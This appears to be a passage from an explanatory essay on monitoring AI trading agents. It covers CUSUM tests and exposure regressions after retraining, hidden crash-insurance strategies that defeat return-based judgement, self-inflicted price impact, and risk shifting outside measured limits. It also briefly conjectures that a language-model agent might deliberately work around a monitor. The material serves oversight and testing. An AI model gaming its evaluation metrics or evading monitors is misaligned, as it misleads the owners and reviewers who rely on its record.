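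Philips and his co-authors contrast their 40 months with the 40 years that people often say it takes to judge a manager. This comparison makes the test look somewhat better than it is. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes 40 years at an information ratio of about 0.3, but only 16 years at a ratio of 0.5. It is also a stricter standard than the test, which gives a false alarm every 84 months on average. At that rate, a manager who stays good for ten years has roughly a three in four chance of setting off at least one. The paper also describes CUSUM as optimal, meaning that no other procedure detects underperformance as quickly for the same rate of false alarms. The underlying theorem assumes that the analyst knows how returns behave both before and after the change, but an analyst rarely knows this about an agent that has just learned something new.

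False alarms are a serious problem because good managers have long bad spells. Morningstar Magazine (2018) considered managers skilled enough to have a 75% chance of beating their benchmark over 15 years. Even those who beat it could easily trail it for nine and a half years during that time. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) tested a version of CUSUM on share funds from 1993 to 2020. Of the managers who set off an alarm, 52.8% failed to improve over the next three years, so firing all of them would have been right only slightly more than half the time. Comparing each manager with similar funds raised the accuracy to 59.5%. The firm developed the method itself, and no independent party has tested it.

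A performance test can also miss an unintended exposure because a profitable bet lowers the score. If our agent has a momentum exposure of 1.1 and the analyst runs the test on its total return, a quarter in which momentum gains 2% lowers the score by about 1.4. A complete loss of stock-picking skill would take 20 months, on average, to raise it by that much. Morgan Stanley Investment Management removes factor returns before running the test, partly for this reason.

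The best reply to the problem of delay is to run the test on exposures instead of performance. To detect a momentum exposure of b where there should be none, an analyst can add this amount to the score each day:

> b × f × (r − b × f ÷ 2) ÷ s²

As before, f is the factor's return, r is the agent's return and s is its daily specific volatility, 0.19%. The amount is positive when the day's return fits an exposure of b better than an exposure of zero. If momentum falls 0.5% and the agent loses 0.55%, the score rises by about 4.2. A threshold of 7.5 limits false alarms to about one every seven years, the same rate as before, but with an exposure of 1.1 the score would typically cross it in about eight trading days. With an exposure of 0.45, it would take about two months. This works because returns give far more precise estimates of betas than of alpha. But the analyst has to choose the factor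 in advance, and running the test on 20 factors would raise false alarms to about one every four months.

### Records made by earlier versions

Retraining causes a different error, which remains even if the estimates have no noise. Suppose an update raises our agent's momentum exposure from 0 to 1.1 overnight. After 21 trading days, a one-year regression contains 231 days of the old policy and 21 of the new one, so its estimate is only about 0.09. The estimate doesn't reach the limit of 0.37 until day 85. By then, an agent that updates monthly has changed four more times.

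| Check | When it would catch the jump |
|---|---|
| Running the new version on stored data | Before its first trade |
| Exposure calculated from holdings | The first evening, if the agent switches portfolios at once |
| CUSUM on momentum exposure | About 8 trading days |
| Regression on the latest 21 days | About 8 trading days |
| Regression on the latest year | About 85 trading days |
| CUSUM on performance | Possibly never |

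The 21-day regression looks as good as the CUSUM on exposure, but its estimate falls outside the limit by chance about 2% of the time, so it gives many more false alarms.

Analysts can do better than a fixed window by recording which version made each trade and starting a new estimate at every update. They can also use this information in a Kalman filter. If they reset the filter's estimate to zero on the day of the update, with a standard error of 1, the estimate will be about 1.0 after five ordinary days, with a standard error of 0.3.

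These remedies fail when designers update the agent before each version has produced enough data to test. Detecting an exposure of 0.45 with a t-statistic of 3 takes about 25 trading days. If the designers update the agent every week, no version runs that long, and the analyst has to assume that successive versions are alike, which is what needs to be tested.

An owner who trusts a trading agent because of its track record may be relying mostly on the behaviour of earlier versions. If the agent has been retrained monthly for three years, the current version has produced at most one thirty-sixth of that record. The rest is evidence about the training process, which may be useful if the process hasn't changed, but it isn't evidence that this month's policy is safe.

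Designers can partly address this by saving every version and testing each one on the same data. If an agent learns after every trade, they can save a copy each night. The copy has to include everything that affects decisions. For a language-model agent, that means the trading code, the prompt, any notes it keeps between sessions and the exact model the vendor was serving. If the agent writes itself the note "buy after falls", its policy has changed even though nobody retrained the model.

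### Bets that leave no trace until they lose

Consider an agent that earns 1% above the cash rate every month, except that in one month out of 120, on average, it loses half its capital. The probability that three years pass without the loss is

> (119 ÷ 120)³⁶ ≈ 74%

An owner should therefore expect to see three clean years. Ruling out a monthly risk this large with 95% confidence would take about 358 clean months, or 30 years. Daily data wouldn't shorten this, because they contain no more crashes than monthly data.

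Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, makes a similar calculation for a loss that occurs in 5% of years. To estimate that probability with a standard error of one percentage point, an analyst would need 475 years of data. Lo also invented a fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show what such a record can look like. Starting with $10 million, it sold put options on the S&P 500 with strike prices about 7% below the market. Lo ran the strategy on actual prices from 1992 to 1999:

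| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly volatility | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund's correlation with the index was 0.60, which together with the two volatilities implies a market beta of about 0.97. A regression would therefore have detected the market exposure, but would still have attributed about 2.3% a month to alpha. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and another 16.2% in September, then gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months, a recovery that might well have made an owner more confident.

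Anyone who saw the fund's holdings would have recognised the strategy, but Lo also describes a second fund that holds no options. It trades 500 stocks, and Lo shows its weekly position in one of them. When the price fell from $40.25 to $36.50, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. When the price recovered to about $39.88, the holding was back to 5,843. The trades follow a formula that reproduces the payoff of having sold a put with a strike price of $25, although they look like ordinary bargain hunting. If the price kept falling, the fund would keep buying. The list of holdings is accurate every week, but most of the risk lies in what the fund will buy next. A learning agent could arrive at the same rule by training on years in which prices recovered after each fall.

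Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove a more general result. A manager with no skill can copy any series of positive excess returns that a skilled manager produces, without knowing how that manager did it, and has a good chance of going undetected for years. For example, to beat a safe asset by 10% in a year with a $100 million fund, the unskilled manager sells options that pay out $110 million in total if an index falls below a chosen level. The manager picks the level so that the options sell for $10 million, which gives the fund exactly enough to cover the payout. The fund gains 10% if the index stays above the level and loses everything if the index falls below it.

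The probability of survival is at least 1 ÷ 1.10, or 91%. (It is at least that because buyers usually pay more for this insurance than the risk alone would justify.) For a series of years, the bound is

> probability of matching the whole record ≥ 1 ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

where x is 1 plus each year's excess return. Ten years at 10% give 1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. The manager could complete the whole trade in a single day each year, so monthly snapshots of the holdings would probably miss it.

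Paying managers differently doesn't solve the problem. In one example, an unskilled manager whose fund starts with $100 million still expects a bonus of about $43 million, even though the bonus is paid only after ten years. Penalties large enough to deter unskilled managers who don't mind risk would also deter skilled ones. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), the later version of the paper, concludes that delayed bonuses and clawbacks (taking back past bonuses) can't prevent this gaming unless investors can also see positions and strategies.

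The argument applies to an agent even though it collects no bonus, because its designers keep or replace it according to its record. Foster and Young note that it makes little difference to investors whether managers are deceiving them or deceiving themselves. An agent can learn to sell crash insurance without any intent to deceive, because doing so scores well whenever the training data contain no crash.

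Some performance measures try to make such records less attractive. Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), whom Foster and Young cite on how easily managers can game the Sharpe ratio and alpha, proposed a "manipulation-proof" measure. With monthly returns r above the cash rate, it is approximately

> score = 12 ÷ (1 − ρ) × ln(average of (1 + r)^(1 − ρ))

The constant ρ sets how heavily large losses count. The measure is meant to prevent a manager without real information from raising the expected score just by trading. The agent that loses half its capital once in 120 months returns an average of 6.9% a year. With ρ = 3, its score over a typical ten years is −3.3%, so the measure correctly rejects it. But over three years without the large loss, the score is 11.9%, because the formula only penalises losses that have happened. If ρ is instead close to 1, the ten-year score rises to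 about 4.9% and the agent looks acceptable.

Separate agents that share a rare source of loss can also look independent. In Lo's example, two market-neutral funds share a source of loss that is active only 0.1% of the time but then has ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary returns. Their correlation is about 0.01 over the whole record and 0.91 while that source is active. An owner who runs several agents to spread risk would see almost no sign of the shared risk in a monthly report.

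### Prices moved by the agent's own trades

An agent's purchases push up the price of what it holds, which can make buying look profitable. Suppose an agent gradually buys $1 million of a share, or 20% of a day's trading volume. If the share has a daily volatility of 1.75%, the square-root law predicts a final price 0.78% above the starting price. The agent paid 0.52% above the starting price on average, so its account shows a gain of about $2,600. If its impact hasn't faded when it sells, it pushes the price back down and receives only 0.26% above the starting price on average, which turns the gain into a loss of about $2,600.

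If the reward is based on each day's account value, the agent is rewarded for the purchase immediately and penalised only when it sells. If the designers retrain the agent before it sells, the training data include the gain but not the loss. The gain can also appear as specific return in a performance attribution, where it looks like good stock picking.

When several learning agents trade in the same market, each one also learns from prices that the others have moved. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) compares reinforcement-learning traders with ideal traders who know how prices form, using a simulated market calibrated to ten American shares, where prices respond to demand. Like the ideal traders, the learning traders bought more when the available information predicted higher returns, and held back as their own trades became large enough to move prices.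 But they held back too little as they grew, and expanded too aggressively when they had more competitors.

The learning agents made lower profits than the ideal traders would have because they explored, trading partly at random to find out what works. One agent's random trades add noise to the price the others learn from, and no agent can separate that noise from its own impact. Gufler and colleagues warn that back-tests on fixed historical prices may therefore overstate how well such strategies work. Their traders each chose between one share and a riskless asset, one period at a time, so the size of the effect in a real market is unknown, but the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on those simplifications.

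A firm can estimate the feedback for a single agent by cancelling one in ten of its planned trades at random and comparing how prices move after cancelled and completed trades. For trades of 4% of a day's volume, the expected impact is 35 basis points and daily price moves are about 175 basis points, so the firm would need roughly 1,100 planned trades, 110 of them cancelled, for a t-statistic of 2. The firm can also value each position at the price it expects to get when selling, which removes the agent's immediate reward for pushing prices up. Neither step shows how other firms' agents will adapt. The impact of a $100 million agent that trades large American companies is probably a minor problem, but it grows with the agent's capital and the number of similar agents.

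### Risk that moves where nobody measures it

When designers train an agent to do well on a measure, or keep only the versions that do, risks that the measure ignores carry no penalty. For example, value at risk at the 95% level is the loss that the portfolio should exceed in only 5% of months. The agent that loses half its capital in one month out of 120 does so in only 0.8% of months, so the size of that loss doesn't affect value at risk. The steady income from the bet may even improve the figure. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level does count the rare loss, which would add about 8 percentage points to it if the data contain the loss at its true frequency.

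The evidence for this kind of shift varies in strength. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* provides the clearest demonstration with learning agents. Its hedgers took on a bet with a large potential loss when trained on a lenient risk measure, but not when trained on a stricter one. Saxena and Stubbs showed with real share data that conventional optimisers take on large exposures to risks missing from their models. Foster and Young proved that some strategies would defeat any judgement based on returns alone, but not that training would find them.

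There seems to be no published experiment that trains a trading agent under a limit on one factor, such as momentum, and then checks whether its exposure to other factors rises. This would be fairly simple to run. A language-model agent might go further and deliberately work around a monitor it recognises, but for trading agents this remains conjecture.

Regulatory filings may not reveal such shifts either. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, examined how much a portfolio's real risk can vary while its filing stays the same. The range was especially wide for portfolios that held options and didn't report value at risk. A fund could therefore hide risk within its filing, though the paper doesn't show that funds do this.

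Selection can produce the problem without any learning. In Lo's calculation, the best of 30 funds with no skill has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.04 over a year, higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners. Designers who train 30 versions of a system and release the one with the best one-year back-test are making the same kind of selection. If a few of the 30 happen to sell insurance against crashes and the test year is calm, those versions are more likely to be released.

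The designers of our agent can partly solve this problem by reserving a second risk model for the reviewer, but the test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a version with a hidden bet has a 10% chance of passing the reserved test by luck. If the designers discard every version that fails and try again, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The designers have then in effect trained on the test, even though it was never part of the reward. Reviewers should therefore record how many versions they have tested, and replace the reserved data or model after a set number of attempts.

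### Checks before a new version trades

Position limits, enforced outside the agent before each trade, cap the damage whatever the agent has learned. They work best when they limit the worst possible payout. Foster and Young's strategy needs a payout larger than the original fund. If our designers capped the payout on all options sold at $5 million, their worst tolerable monthly loss, then selling protection against a 1-in-120 event at a fair price would bring in only about $42,000 a month, or 0.5% of capital a year. The cap makes the bet survivable and removes most of the fake alpha. It wouldn't stop an agent from reproducing an option by trading shares. Preventing that requires separate limits on each holding.

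Designers can also replay stored situations through each new version. They save the agent's inputs from, say, 250 past evenings, run the old and new versions on each, and put both sets of portfolios through the risk model. Because the inputs are identical, differences between the two sets can't be due to changes in the market. A jump in momentum exposure from 0 to 1.1 would be obvious after a few evenings. A language-model agent needs several runs per evening because its output can vary between runs. Designers can also use replays to remove or alter one input at a time, as in the news ablations.

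Replay is a weaker test when today's decision depends on yesterday's holdings. The designers then have to let each version trade through the whole period with its own portfolio, and the stored prices won't respond to its trades. The new version may also have trained on the replayed evenings. If so, its good results there are weak evidence of skill, but its exposures are still informative.

Running the new version without money avoids the second difficulty, because it makes its choices on live data that wasn't available when it was trained. Twenty trading days give 20 new portfolios, which is enough to check exposures but far too few to judge skill or reveal a rare loss. Simulated trades also don't move prices, so a firm can follow this stage by trading a small amount of real money to measure its costs. By the square-root law of market impact, trading at 1% of full size has a tenth of the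 impact per dollar, so the firm can use the measured costs to estimate those at full size before committing the rest.

Testers can find hidden options with stress inputs, which are artificial market conditions fed to the agent to see what it does. Ordinary stress scenarios apply a price fall to today's holdings and leave out the purchases the agent would make on the way down. If an agent holds $1 million of a share and buys another $1 million after each 10% fall, four such falls in a row would cost it about $905,000, compared with $344,000 on the original holding alone. A tester who runs the agent through the whole fall can see this in an afternoon, whereas the owner of Lo's second fund might have waited years.

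There is some evidence that stress tests help human managers. Cassar and Gerakos found that hedge funds that used value at risk and stress tests had more accurate expectations of how they would perform in a short bear market. Funds with formal risk models also did significantly better in the worst months of 2008. Funds that choose to run these tests may be more careful in other ways, so the tests may not fully explain these results. With a learning agent, testers also have to guess which conditions matter, and a neural network's response to a crash unlike anything in its training data may be close to arbitrary. A test that reveals such a response before release is still useful.

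Freezing updates makes the record easier to interpret, since every trade comes from the same policy. If our designers retrain quarterly instead of monthly, a regression at the end of each quarter estimates momentum exposure with a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.16 after a month. Alpha is still hard to estimate after a full quarter, with a standard error of 6% a year.

A frozen policy can also become outdated, and its exposures can still drift. Designers can limit these problems by training a new version in the background while the approved one trades, and switching only when the new version has passed its tests. They should also decide beforehand what to do if the live version fails between releases. They could go back to the previous version, but its target portfolio may be very different, and moving $200 million of positions in one morning would be expensive.
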